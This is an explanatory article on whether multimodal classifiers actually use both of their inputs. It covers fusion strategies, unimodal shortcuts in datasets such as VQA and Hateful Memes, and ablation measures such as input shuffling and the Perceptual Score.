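# Do multimodal classifiers use both of their inputs? Dominance of one modality, single-input shortcuts, and the effect of fusion and training order

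## What does it mean for a classifier to use both of its inputs?

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "melanoma" or "no melanoma". A multimodal classifier takes two or more kinds of input for each case, such as a photograph and a table of patient data, and outputs one class. Each kind of input is called a modality, and common ones are images, text, audio and tables. A model that receives only one modality is unimodal.

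People build multimodal classifiers because one modality is often not enough to determine the answer. *Fusion of medical imaging and electronic health records using deep learning* (Huang, Pareek and colleagues, 2020) explains that the same chest X-ray findings may suggest pneumonia in a patient with a fever and a raised white cell count, but lung cancer or fluid in the lungs in a patient without those signs. Across the 17 studies it reviews, models that combined images with health records generally outperformed one-input models, with accuracy gains of 1.2% to 27.7%.

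A model can take in two modalities and still base nearly all its answers on one. This is called modality dominance if the neglected modality carries useful information. Overall accuracy alone does not show it.

### A network with two inputs

A small artificial task makes the parts easy to see, because anyone can work out the right answers by hand. In *A Step towards Interpretable Multimodal AI Models with MultiFIX*, Malafaia, Schlender and colleagues (2025) generated 1,000 noisy pictures of 200 by 200 pixels. A circle, a rectangle and a triangle each appear in a picture independently with probability one half. Every picture comes with a table row of ten random numbers between 0 and 1. In the two simplest tasks, the label depends only on whether the picture contains a circle and whether the first number, x1, exceeds the second, x2. Each condition holds half the time, independently of the other.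 The network receives the pixels, the ten numbers and the correct label, but is not told directly whether either condition holds.

An encoder turns one modality into a list of numbers, its features. Here the picture encoder is a standard image network (a ResNet), the table encoder is a small fully connected network, and each puts out at most three features. The fusion part joins the two lists, and further layers turn the result into a probability for each label. Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, who worked on answering questions about pictures, write this arrangement as one formula. For the circle task it becomes:

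*prediction = c( m( e₁(picture), e₂(table row) ) )*

where *e₁* and *e₂* are the encoders, *m* is the fusion and *c* is the final classifier.

Training adjusts the weights of all these parts to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Because the loss depends only on that probability, two networks that produce the same probabilities have the same loss, even if one of them does not use the picture. *UniMod* (2026) reports a medical example in which a network fine-tuned on images and text together brought its joint loss down to 0.026, while the loss from the image side alone stayed at 0.774.

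Designers can join the modalities at different depths. Early fusion joins the raw inputs before any encoder. Intermediate fusion joins features, as in the circle network. Late fusion joins predictions, for example by averaging the probabilities from a picture model and a table model.

Authors define early, intermediate and late fusion differently, so the terms alone are a poor guide when comparing results. Sleeman, Kapoor and Ghosh (2021) complain of this in their survey, *Multimodal Classification*, and their own "late fusion" includes joining learned features. *Imaging-anchored multiomics in cardiovascular disease* counts joining lightly processed image measurements as early fusion. Huang and colleagues' definitions depend on how the encoders are trained as well as where the inputs are joined. They call fusion joint or intermediate only if the loss flows back into the encoders, and early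 if the encoders are trained beforehand and frozen. The circle network with frozen encoders is therefore intermediate fusion by Malafaia's definition and early fusion by Huang's.

The terms are clearer if "early", "intermediate" and "late" describe only where the inputs are joined, and separate terms describe the order of training. Joint (or end-to-end) training means training every part together from the start on one loss. Sequential training means training one or more encoders first and freezing them. Hybrid training means training the encoders first and then the whole network together.

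Sometimes the disagreement is only about wording. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, use "late fusion" for a network that adds the features from two encoders and passes the sum to a linear classifier. Because the classifier is linear, adding the features is equivalent to adding a separate score for each encoder, so both labels fit. This equivalence generally fails when a nonlinear layer comes after the features are combined.

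### Data, task and model

Whether a classifier uses both inputs can be a question about the data, the task or the trained model, and people often mistake an answer about one for an answer about another.

Do both inputs contain useful information? Suppose the label is "circle", and the table has an extra column in which the drawing program recorded whether it drew one. Either input alone is then enough to determine the label.

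The unimodal ceiling is the best score that any model could reach from one modality alone. A task requires both inputs when the best score with both is higher than either modality's ceiling. If either input alone is enough to reach that best score, the task does not require both.

Reliance is a property of a trained model, and it means how much the model's predictions depend on a given modality. On the extra-column task, one network may take the answer from the pixels, another from the column and a third from both, all with perfect scores, so only a test on the network itself can show which inputs it uses. Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, ran such a test on a network that recognises hand gestures from colour images and depth measurements. The network has one branch for each modality, with connections between them, and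 they replaced the signals passing between the branches with their average. The colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without depth information, while the depth branch lost 1% without colour information. These figures apply only to that network and don't show how useful the colour images could be to a network trained differently.

The three answers can all differ. In the datasets that Cadene and colleagues discuss, most bananas are yellow, so a model can answer "yellow" to a question about a banana's colour from the words alone. The picture also shows the colour, but the dataset seldom requires a model to use it, and a strongly biased model doesn't. This kind of pattern is called a unimodal shortcut because it lies in one modality and predicts the label well enough for training to neglect the other.

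### Redundant, unique and combined information

Whether a task requires both inputs depends on how the information is spread between them. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, sort this information into three kinds, and *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) uses the same scheme. Redundant information is present in both inputs, like the circle and the column that records it. Unique information is present in only one input. Without the extra column, for example, only the picture carries the label "circle". Synergistic information is available only when the two inputs are combined.

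In the AND task, the label is "yes" when there is a circle and x1 > x2. In the XOR ("exclusive or") task, it is "yes" when exactly one of these is true. XOR is a pure case of interaction, an effect of two modalities together that is not the sum of their separate effects. When there is a circle, the answer is "yes" if x1 is below x2 and "no" if x1 is above it, so the circle has no effect of its own.

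For XOR, Liang and colleagues give one bit of information, all of it synergistic. (One bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.) For AND, they give 0.31 bits redundant, 0.5 bits synergistic and nothing unique. Redundancy here concerns the label, so the two inputs can be redundant even though circles and table numbers are unrelated. A missing circle settles the answer as "no", and an x1 below x2 does so equally well. The other 0.5 bits are synergistic because half of all cases have a circle, which leaves the answer completely open until the table is also used. How best to measure these amounts is less settled than what the terms mean. *Multimodal Fusion Interactions* (2023) calls the extension of information theory to three or more variables an open challenge.

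### What one input can score on AND and XOR

Four kinds of case occur equally often.

| Circle in the picture | x1 > x2 | AND label | XOR label |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no |
| no | yes | no | yes |
| yes | no | no | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | no |

Balanced accuracy is the score to use. It is the share of each class that a model labels correctly, averaged over the classes. With two classes, a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5, because it labels all of one class correctly and none of the other.

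When a model for AND is given only the picture, the answer is certainly "no" if there is no circle. If there is a circle, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and nothing else in the picture helps. A model that answers "yes" whenever there is a circle and "no" otherwise gets all the "yes" cases right, since each contains a circle, and two of the three kinds of "no" case. Its balanced accuracy is (1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.833.

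No other policy that uses only the picture does better. Let *a* be the share of pictures with a circle that the model answers "yes" to, and *b* the share of pictures without a circle that it answers "yes" to. The balanced accuracy is (1 + 2*a*/3 − 2*b*/3) / 2, which is highest at *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. By symmetry, a model that uses only the table has the same maximum.

Accuracy alone does not show which inputs a model uses. Answering "yes" to every circle is right in three of the four rows, for an accuracy of 0.75, the highest any one-input policy can reach. A model that ignores both inputs and always answers "no" also gets 0.75.

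For XOR, the answer is "yes" half the time whether or not there is a circle, and the same is true of x1 > x2. A model that uses only one input therefore scores 0.5. *MultiFIX* (Malafaia, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) had earlier paired the circle with a different table fact, whether three of the numbers add up to more than 1.5. That is also true half the time, so a one-input model still can't score above 0.5.

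A model whose predictions depend on only one input cannot score above the ceiling, so a score above it proves that the predictions depend on both. A score at or below the ceiling does not settle the question. The jointly trained circle network scored above the ceiling on both AND (0.939) and XOR (0.899). The test does not measure how much the predictions depend on each input. A network that scores just over the 0.833 ceiling on AND could be relying on the picture nearly always and on the table only occasionally.

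A score below the ceiling does not show whether a classifier uses both inputs. A network that learned "or" instead of "and" would answer "yes" when either fact holds. It would depend on both inputs, yet score only (1 + 1/3) / 2 = 0.667 on the AND task. A network that got every XOR case wrong would score 0, and it would also need both inputs to do so.

A trained one-input model can score well below the ceiling for one input. On AND, the one-input models of Malafaia and colleagues reached only 0.607 with the picture and 0.693 with the table, far short of 0.833. This is probably because the labels split evenly among pictures with a circle, so training pushes the predicted probability towards one half, and small accidents determine which side of the threshold each picture lands on. If half of them land on "yes", the formula above gives 0.667, which is close to both models' scores. A two-input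 network that scored 0.78 would comfortably beat both models, but because 0.78 is still below 0.833, this would not show that it uses both inputs.

A model can also score above a ceiling by accident. The table-only model scored 0.552 on XOR, though it cannot have used the picture. Random guesses on 1,000 cases would usually score within about 0.03 of one half, so lucky guessing alone does not explain this well. Circles may have made up slightly more or less than half of the sample. If they appeared in 60% of pictures, the table alone could reach 0.6. The team also chose the training settings by their average loss over the five folds of the data, which can raise the resulting score a little. A score must therefore be clearly above the ceiling to prove that a model uses both inputs.

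The ceiling, meaning the best accuracy possible from one input alone, depends on the data as well as on the rule that sets the label. If the circle and x1 > x2 agreed in nine cases out of ten, the picture alone could reach 0.955 on AND, and a score of 0.9 would no longer show that a classifier uses both inputs. For real data, nobody can calculate the ceiling exactly, so it has to be estimated.

### The names of the problem

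Researchers use many names for modality dominance and related effects. *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (2023) lists five and treats them as one phenomenon. The terms overlap, but each emphasizes a different aspect, and a network can fit one description without fitting another.

Cadene and colleagues use "unimodal bias" to describe both datasets and models, and they emphasize statistical regularities in one input. *Understanding Unimodal Bias* emphasizes timing instead, using the term to mean that a network learns from its inputs at different times during joint training. A network could be biased in this sense for a while and still end up using both inputs.

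Wu and colleagues' "greedy learning" hypothesis is that a network comes to rely on the modality it learns from fastest and does not go on to learn from the others. They assume that each modality predicts the label to some degree by itself, which excludes XOR, where neither input does.

In Huang and colleagues' theory of "modality competition", only some encoders learn good features during joint training. These are the encoders whose random starting weights happen to correlate better with their modality. The outcome could therefore change from one random start to the next, even with the same data.

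An encoder shows "modality laziness" when it learns less from its input in joint training than it would have learned alone. Du, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning*, tested for this by freezing trained encoders and fitting a linear classifier on top of each. On a set of action videos, an encoder for motion between frames reached 75.0% when trained alone and 48.1% after joint training with a linear fusion layer. The comparison makes sense only if the input helps predict the label by itself. On XOR, a perfect circle detector would score 0.5 in this test, the same as an encoder that had learned nothing. Du's team make a similar exception for questions about pictures, where the correct answer for a picture depends on the question. Later authors use the term more loosely; *MSCR* (2026), for example, applies "laziness" to any strong preference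 for the dominant modality.

*Modal Aphasia* (2025) points out that "modality imbalance" has two meanings. For classifiers, it means that one modality outperforms the others in joint training. For large models that answer questions about images, it means that the model relies too heavily on the text.

The term "modality collapse" needs the most care. *MiMIC* (2026) uses it to describe a single model that fails to integrate its modalities and overfits to a dominant one. *Prompts Without Evidence* (2026) defines it by comparing two models. If a unimodal model does about as well as the multimodal one, this is supposed to reveal that one modality is not meaningfully used. That inference fails on the task with the extra column, where a picture-only model and a two-input model both score 1.0, yet the two-input model may depend on the column for every answer.

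## Can the task be solved from one input alone?

Unimodal shortcuts usually get into a dataset while people are collecting it. The best-documented case is visual question answering, in which a program answers a plain-English question about a picture. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the task with a dataset of about 250,000 pictures and 760,000 questions. The people who wrote the questions could see the pictures, so they asked "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" only about pictures that had one. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that answering "yes" to every question that starts with "Do you see a" scores 87%, without using the picture or the rest of the question. "Tennis" is right for 41% of the questions that start with "What sport is", and "2" is right for 39% of those that start with "How many".

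Balancing the answers across the whole dataset would not remove such a shortcut. In the circle task with the extra column, "yes" and "no" are equally common overall, but the column alone determines every answer. To prevent the shortcut, the answer to each individual question must be uncertain without the picture.

### Training a model on one input

The first test for a shortcut is to train a model on only one of the inputs and compare its score with the full model's. On the original VQA data, Goyal and colleagues' question-only model scored 48.2%. The same design with the picture added scored 54.4%, and the winner of the 2016 VQA challenge scored 60.4%. The picture made little difference on yes-or-no questions. In a similar comparison in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017), the question-only model scored 79.1% on these questions and the challenge winner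 scored 81.6%.

These scores show that the data permit a shortcut, but not that the winner used it. The same was true in the circle task with the extra column. Suppose that column is now right in only nine cases out of ten. One two-input network could score 0.9 by copying the column, and another could score 0.9 by recognising circles in the pixels and misclassifying one picture in ten.

When the column is wrong, the copying network is always wrong, but the network that uses the pixels is still right 90% of the time. They would score 50% and 90% on a test set where the column is right only half the time, and 0% and 90% on one where it is always wrong. Most of the datasets that followed VQA are attempts to collect cases of this kind.

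A low baseline score doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because a better one-input model might use it. Malafaia's one-input models for AND, for example, scored well below the best score possible with one input.

### Two pictures for every question

Goyal and colleagues built VQA v2 by giving each question a second picture with a different answer. They showed online workers the question, its answer and the 24 pictures most similar to the original, and asked them to pick one where the question still made sense but the answer changed. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new picture. A question-only model gives the same answer for both pictures, so it can't be right about both.

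The table gives scores in percent. "Old" is the original VQA data and "new" is VQA v2.

| Model | Trained on old, tested on old | Trained on old, tested on new | Trained on new, tested on new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.2 | 41.4 | 43.0 |
| Same design with picture | 54.4 | 47.6 | 51.6 |
| 2016 challenge winner | 60.4 | 54.2 | 59.1 |

The middle column is the relevant one for models trained on the old data. The challenge winner lost 6 points overall and nearly 11 on yes-or-no questions, which Goyal and colleagues take as confirmation that it had learned the shortcuts. Some of the loss may instead come from the new pictures, which closely resemble the old ones and are harder to tell apart. But the question-only model, which never receives a picture, lost almost 7 points from the change in answers alone.

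A question-only model still scores 43% on data built to defeat it, partly because the balancing is incomplete. For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable second picture (it is hard to find a banana that isn't yellow, for example), and about 9% of the second pictures turned out to have the same answer as the first. So out of 100 original questions, about 78 gained a second picture, and about 71 of those gained a different answer. That makes 178 cases, of which a question-only model must get at least 71 wrong, so a model that always gave the best answer to each question could reach about 60% without any picture. This bound is generous, because the same wording recurs with many pictures and many answers. Still, the challenge winner's 59.1% is below it, so that score alone doesn't prove that the winner used the pictures.

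The pairs allow a much better test. The question is identical within a pair, so a model that gives two different answers must have used the picture. Goyal and colleagues applied this test to another model of the time, HieCoAtt, which had scored 57.1% on the old data. The question-only baseline reached 84% of that score. After training on the old data only, HieCoAtt gave different answers in 40.1% of the pairs, so the picture changed its answers quite often despite the strong baseline. However, it got both answers right in only 13.5% of pairs. Training on the new data raised the share of pairs with different answers to 50.6% and the share with both answers right to 17.7%.

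### Different answers in training and testing

A model can still gain on VQA v2 by learning which answers are common, because the training and test sets have similar answers to similar questions. Agrawal and colleagues removed that gain in VQA-CP ("changing priors") by re-sorting the existing questions. They grouped all questions with the same opening words and the same answer, and put each group entirely into training or entirely into testing. This changes which answers are common but keeps the kinds of pictures the same. In the version made from the original VQA data, the most common answer to "What sport" is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in testing.

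On the re-sorted version of VQA v2, the question-only model fell from 43.0% to 16.0% and the challenge winner from 59.7% to 36.3%. A rule that gives the most common training answer for each type of question fell from 32.1% to 8.8%, and would have scored zero there if the human answerers had always agreed. Re-sorting also changed how the models ranked. On the original VQA data, a stacked attention network beat a neural module network, a model assembled from parts to suit each question, by 55.9% to 54.8%. On the re-sorted version of that data, the module network won by 29.6% to 26.9%.

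These drops are stronger evidence about the models than a question-only baseline is, because a model that depended only on what the picture showed would not have learned to guess answers from the question's wording. But the test is also harsh. For questions that begin "Is the person", the sorting rule can put every "no" into training and every "yes" into testing. Training then contains no example of that type where a different picture leads to a different answer, so it does little to teach the model to use the picture. On yes-or-no questions the challenge winner scored 41.0%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. That score reflects what it learned from one-sided data. It might well have used the pictures if the training data had rewarded doing so, and its 20-point lead over the question-only model suggests that it used them to some extent anyway.

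### Memes with one part replaced

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) applied the idea of paired cases to classifying memes, which are pictures with captions on them, as hateful or not. A friendly caption can become an insult over a different picture. For memes that raters had judged hateful, the dataset's makers at Facebook AI collected "benign confounders", minimal replacements of the picture or the caption that make the meme harmless. The search also identified memes that were hateful through one input alone, because if no new caption makes a meme harmless, the picture itself must be hateful. Nearly all the one-input cases were hateful in their text.

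The paper argues that only a multimodal system can solve this task. That is true for a perfect score, but the dataset's design allows a model to get most memes right from one input. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) gives the mix as 40% memes that are hateful only through the combination, 10% that are hateful through one input, 20% harmless memes with a replaced picture, 20% with a replaced caption and 10% unrelated harmless memes. In a set of 100, then, 20 harmless memes have the same caption as a hateful one. If each has its own hateful partner, a text-only model must misclassify one meme in each of those 20 pairs, but nothing in the design stops it from getting the other 80 memes right. The pairing by itself therefore limits a text-only model to 80% accuracy, and the same limit applies to a picture-only model. *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal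 Deep Learning Approaches* (2020) quotes 64.73% for the leading methods of the time, which is below that limit, so their accuracy doesn't show that they combined the two inputs.

A text-only model won't necessarily come near 80%, but there was at least one pattern it could learn. *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) observes that most of the replacement captions just describe the picture, so a plain description is a sign of a harmless meme whatever the picture shows. The paper also notes that many baseline models concentrated on the text. For a later round, the organisers added harmless confounders that VisualBERT had misclassified, which makes the test harder, especially for models that resemble VisualBERT.

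### Twenty-three benchmarks compared

VQA v2 and VQA-CP both targeted shortcuts in the wording of questions. In *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026) measured the shortcuts that remain in 23 visual question answering benchmarks, many of them recent. They used the majority vote of three sizes of Cambrian-1, an already trained multimodal language model, rather than training one-input models. They ran each benchmark with both inputs intact, with the picture replaced by a random one from another item, with the question replaced in the same way, and with both replaced. They preferred random replacements to blanks because a model may react unpredictably to a blank picture, which is an unusual input.

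The last run gives the chance level. Dependence on text is the score with only the question intact minus the chance level, and dependence on the picture is the score with only the picture intact minus the chance level. Here are the scores for seven of the benchmarks, in percent.

| Benchmark | Both intact | Only question intact | Only picture intact | Neither intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (is an object present?) | 90 | 56 | 50 | 50 |
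| COCO (counting and locating objects) | 80 | 26 | 28 | 26 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 39 | 37 | 24 | 19 |
| AI2D (diagrams) | 77 | 61 | 30 | 26 |
| MMMU (college exams) | 45 | 38 | 31 | 27 |
| MMMU-Pro (its successor) | 25 | 16 | 18 | 14 |
| MMBench, English (general abilities) | 84 | 37 | 72 | 31 |

Only four of the 23 benchmarks (POPE, COCO, MME and V\*) mainly required both inputs together. POPE and MME did so because they include questions with opposite answers about the same pictures. On the other 19, models could get much of their score from at least one input alone. On ScienceQA, models scored 2 points higher with the right picture than with a random one.

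The most surprising row is MMBench, where the models scored 72% even when each question was replaced with one from another example. Madaan and colleagues found the same effect, though weaker, in SEED-Bench, Q-Bench, MM-Star and several other benchmarks, including some designed to stop models from answering from the text alone. They attribute this to the designers concentrating on text shortcuts and allowing shortcuts through the image.

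A model may be able to answer a question it has not received by guessing it from the answer options. In the examples Madaan and colleagues print, the options stay in place when the question changes. One picture shows two creatures, with the options "competitive", "parasitic", "symbiotic" and "predatory", and the replacement question asks where the giraffe is. Anyone can guess the original question from those options, and so could a model. "Picture only" therefore means the picture plus the options, so part of this picture shortcut is in the text. A benchmark that asked for free answers would remove the shortcut, and Madaan and colleagues recommend moving in that direction.

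I would put less weight on the claim that removing text shortcuts *produced* the picture ones.

The best available comparison is between MMMU and its redesign, MMMU-Pro. The advantage from the question alone fell from 11 points to 2, while the advantage from the picture alone stayed at about 4, so the redesign mostly removed the question shortcut but not the picture shortcut. The broader claim rests on comparing benchmarks with entirely different questions, which can show that picture shortcuts are common in the newer benchmarks but not what caused them.

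Averages can also hide differences between question types. On COCO, the question alone scores 26% overall, which equals chance, but it scores 54% on relative location, where chance is 32%, and 4% on counting, where chance is 22%. Missing information can't explain a score so far below chance. The models probably answered zero because the replacement image contained none of the objects they were asked about. Replacing an input can therefore mislead a model, and the resulting score may be far lower than that of a model trained on questions alone.

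Larger models did better both with one input and with two. From the smallest Cambrian-1 model to the largest, the MMMU score rose from 35% to 42% with only the question intact, and from 42% to 49% with both inputs intact. Having the correct picture therefore added 7 points for both models.

### Choosing the baseline

A full model's lead also depends on which one-input model it is compared with. In *REVELIO*, Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell whether a person was doing an easy or a demanding task. The 83 participants did memory tests, drove in a simulator or played video games while sensors recorded six body signals, such as heart activity and skin conductance, and an eye tracker recorded pupil size and eye movement. The score is the probability that a network ranks a random recording from a demanding task above a random one from an easy task, so guessing gives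 0.5.

The network that combined all eight signals did better than a single signal in 61 of 64 comparisons. It did better than the best single signal in only 16 of 24 comparisons, which covered eight sets of tasks and three types of network. The average lead was 0.014, and only four of the leads were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. None of the eight deficits was significant. Oppelt and colleagues chose the best signal by its test score, which biases that score upward and makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the combined network. With 83 people and 24 tests, a small real lead could also easily fail to reach significance.

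The answer depends even more on what counts as one input. Three of fusion's four significant leads are on the complete dataset, where it scored 0.82 to 0.83 and the best single signal, eye movement, scored 0.73 to 0.78. But pupil size and eye movement come from the same eye tracker, and networks that received both and no body signals scored 0.83 to 0.85. If the eye tracker counts as one modality, fusion has no lead on the complete dataset.

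Adding a signal sometimes lowered the score. One type of network scored 0.73 on the complete dataset with an electrical recording of the heart alone, and 0.55 with an optical pulse measurement added. An extra input can't lower the best possible score, since a network can ignore it, so the drop must have come from training. A two-input model that fails to beat a one-input baseline may therefore be using the second input badly rather than ignoring it.

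### What people need and what a model uses

People can also serve as the one-input baseline. In *Read, Look or Listen?*, Madvil, Bitton and Schwartz (2023) tested people on questions from TVQA, a set of 150,000 five-choice questions about clips from six television series. Separate groups of workers received each question with only the video frames, only the subtitles or only the sound. Five people answered each version, and a question counted as answerable from an input if the majority got it right. The team collected answers for several hundred questions, then trained classifiers to extend the labels to the rest of the validation set.

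By this estimate, 99% of the questions are answerable from a single input, and more than 70% from at least two inputs separately. The 99% figure is imprecise because the classifiers were right only 74% to 81% of the time on test questions, although the human answers alone gave similar results. The three inputs were almost equal, at 63% for frames, 61% for subtitles and 62% for sound. Earlier work that used models as the baseline had found that TVQA favours text. Those models may have been better at reading than at interpreting pictures, which would explain the disagreement, since a model's one-input score depends on its skill with that input as well as the information in it.

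Madvil and colleagues then wrote 150 questions that could not be answered from any single input. MERLOT Reserve, a model trained on all three inputs, scored 41% on these and 83% on the original validation set. The new questions may also be harder in other ways, so the drop may not be entirely due to the need to combine inputs.

Their results for MERLOT Reserve on the original questions distinguish quite well between what the dataset allows and what the model does. On questions that people could answer from any one of the three inputs, the model scored 88% with all three, 85% with only the subtitles and 62% with only the frames, so it was much better at using the subtitles even though the frames were enough for people. On questions that only the frames could answer, it scored 74% with all its inputs, far above the 20% expected from guessing. Unless the model could pick out the right answers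 from the answer options alone when people could not, it was using the frames when it needed them.

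## What happens to a prediction when one input is removed, swapped or contradicted?

Researchers can learn from a dataset which inputs are enough to answer a question. To find out which inputs a trained network relies on, they change an input, keep the network's weights fixed, and see how the predictions change. They can blank the input, replace it with an average, shuffle it between examples, or swap in one that points to a different label. These tests can give different results even for a very simple model.

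### A model with two copies of the answer

Suppose the label is +1 in half of cases and −1 in the rest, and two inputs, A and B, always equal the label. The model outputs the sign of 0.6A + 0.4B.

| Change | Result when the label is +1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 100% |
| A set to 0 | 0.4 | 100% |
| B set to 0 | 0.6 | 100% |
| A shuffled | 1.0 or −0.2, equally often | 50% |
| B shuffled | 1.0 or 0.2, equally often | 100% |

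Setting an input to 0 also replaces it with its average, since +1 and −1 are equally common.

B has 40% of the weight in the model, but blanking or shuffling it does not lower accuracy. When either input is blanked, the other still contains the answer, so the model appears to need neither. Shuffling A lowers accuracy but shuffling B does not, because B can never override A, so the model appears to use only A.

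The accuracy that remains after an input is removed is often more informative than the accuracy lost. When A is set to 0 in every case, the model can get the answer only from B, so a score of 100% proves that it can use B. A model that computed 1.0A + 0B would have to guess. Shuffling doesn't distinguish these two models, because both drop to 50% when A is shuffled and stay at 100% when B is shuffled.

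### Blank inputs are still inputs

A network that takes a picture as input needs a value for every pixel, so "removing" the picture means replacing it with another, usually a black or white one. In the AND task, the label is "yes" if the picture contains a circle and x1 > x2. A perfect network that treats a blank picture as one without a circle predicts "no" for every example, and its balanced accuracy falls from 1 to 0.5. A model trained on the table alone could reach 0.833, so the drop overstates how much the picture adds. Replacing the table with a row of zeros or averages causes the same problem, because x1 is then not greater than x2 and the prediction is again "no".

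Jain, Salman and colleagues warn in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) that blacking out pixels can itself bias a test. They recommend transformers, which process a picture as a list of patches and can therefore leave some out. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that filling pixels with any fixed value, including the mean, does not necessarily remove information. In one of its examples, the model seems to base its prediction on the pattern of the mask rather than on the rest of the picture.

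The result can also depend on where in the network an input is removed. *Malformer* (2026) describes a malware detector with four inputs (text, graph, audio and image). Replacing the image with all zeros or all ones heavily skewed the detector's predictions, but setting the output of the image branch to zero lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 97.9%. Training had included dropout, which sets random outputs to zero, so the rest of the network had learned to handle zeros at that point.

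Replacing an input with its average can be just as unusual as replacing it with zero. In the example with two copies of the answer, the average of A is 0, a value that A never takes. *Beyond Local Surprise* (2026) compared zeros, random noise and averages on a retrieval system that uses images and text. All three reduced the system's scores to nearly nothing, so the choice didn't matter there. It will matter more for a network that can still do well with one input.

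A large drop in accuracy after an input is blanked can overstate how much the model relies on that input. *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) replaced each of a model's two inputs in turn with zero vectors. Accuracy fell from about 0.97 to 0.34 without the second input and to 0.06 without the first, which the paper takes as confirmation of "genuine cross-modal integration". But the model had trained on sequences with both inputs present, so part of the drop may have occurred because the zeros were unfamiliar. Shuffling the inputs would be a useful check.

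Blanking also forces an ordinary classifier to choose a label when it may have nothing to base the choice on, because it has no "none of the above" option. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025) calls this setting ill-posed and adds that option. Gemini-2.0-Flash chose it only 3% of the time when asked what a blacked-out video showed.

### Removing one input to predict the other

In *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021) removed input from one modality to measure how much a model's handling of the other depends on it. They tested five networks pretrained on captioned pictures. Pretraining had included filling in hidden words and naming the objects in hidden picture regions, so the test could use the same two tasks.

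In one test, they hid a phrase such as "girl" and had the network predict it with the whole picture, with the picture minus the region showing the girl, or with no picture. They replaced removed regions with the average feature vector. In the other test, they hid a region and had the network predict its object class with the full caption, with the caption minus the phrase for that object, or with no caption. They replaced removed words with the mask token used in pretraining.

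Removing the whole picture raised the loss on hidden words by up to 25%. Removing the whole caption raised the loss on hidden regions by only 1% to 10%, and removing just the matching phrase raised it by 0.5% to 3%. The networks used pictures to predict words much more than they used words to predict pictures, so how much a network relies on its other input can depend on what it is predicting.

The two percentages come from different loss functions, so their ratio means little. The caption's small effect is still surprising, because the caption often names the hidden object. Frank and colleagues tried a different loss, different starting weights, pretraining on pictures first, and stricter hiding of overlapping regions, but none of these changed the pattern. They suspect the cause is the training labels, which came from an automatic object detector. Where they could compare the detector's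 top label with a human label, the two matched only 38% of the time, so captions may have been little help in predicting the detector's labels.

The 25% also depends on more than how useful pictures are. Without the picture, the networks predicted words worse than a text-only network trained on the same captions. A network always trained with pictures may predict poorly without them, even when the words alone would support a better guess.

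### Shuffling and the Perceptual Score

Shuffling avoids made-up blanks, because every replacement is a real input from another example. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, turned it into a measure of how much a model relies on a modality *M*:

*P(M) = (accuracy with all inputs − accuracy with M shuffled) / Z*

To calculate the second accuracy, they keep each example's label and other inputs but replace its *M* with the one from a randomly chosen test example. They average over five draws per example and repeat the whole calculation five times.

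*Z* puts the drop on a common scale and can be set in two ways. Task normalisation sets *Z* to 1 minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, so it compares the drop with the largest possible gain over that baseline. Model normalisation sets *Z* to the model's own accuracy, so it gives the share of that accuracy lost to shuffling.

LXMERT, a network for answering questions about pictures, scored 68.97% on VQA v2 and 36.46% with the pictures shuffled, a drop of 32.51 points. Always giving the most common answer scores 31.42%, which is 68.58 points below a perfect score, so the task-normalised score for the pictures is 32.51 / 68.58, or 47%. The model-normalised score divides the drop by LXMERT's own accuracy, 68.97, and is also 47%. Shuffling the questions lowered accuracy by 41.56 points, about 60% with either normalisation. In the example with two copies of the answer, input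 A scores 100% with task normalisation and 50% with model normalisation, and input B scores zero with both.

The choice of normalisation can change the conclusion. Gat and colleagues infer from low picture scores on yes-or-no questions that models mostly ignore the picture when answering them. LXMERT's model-normalised picture score is only 24% on those questions, against 72% on questions whose answer is neither yes or no nor a number. But a random picture still leads to the right yes-or-no answer about half the time by chance, so even a perfect model that depended entirely on the picture would score only about 50%. With task normalisation, LXMERT's two scores are 41% and 46%, which give the claim little support.

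The evidence is much stronger for CSS, which was then the leading method on VQA-CP, the dataset re-sorted so that the common answers differ between training and testing. On yes-or-no questions, CSS scored 83.11% with the right pictures and 82.52% with shuffled ones. CSS creates extra training examples by hiding important objects or words and changing the answer, which also evened out the answers. For questions starting with "is a", the original training answers were all "yes" and the test answers were all "no". After training on an even mix, CSS answered "no" 99% of the time.

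Gat and colleagues suspected that the change in answer frequencies, rather than better use of pictures, explained CSS's success. They trained an older method, LMH, with CSS's training samples but left the pictures and questions unaltered. Its accuracy on the whole dataset rose from 52.2% to 57.5%, almost matching CSS's 57.9%.

Shuffling also exposed a shortcut in SocialIQ, where a model receives a video, a question and a proposed answer and decides whether the answer is correct. Shuffling the proposed answers lowered the score of the better of two networks by 10.3 points, compared with 3.0 for shuffling the videos and 2.2 for the questions. Correct answers tended to be cheerful and wrong ones negative, so a ready-made sentiment detector with no training on the task scored 66.7%, close to the network's 67.4%.

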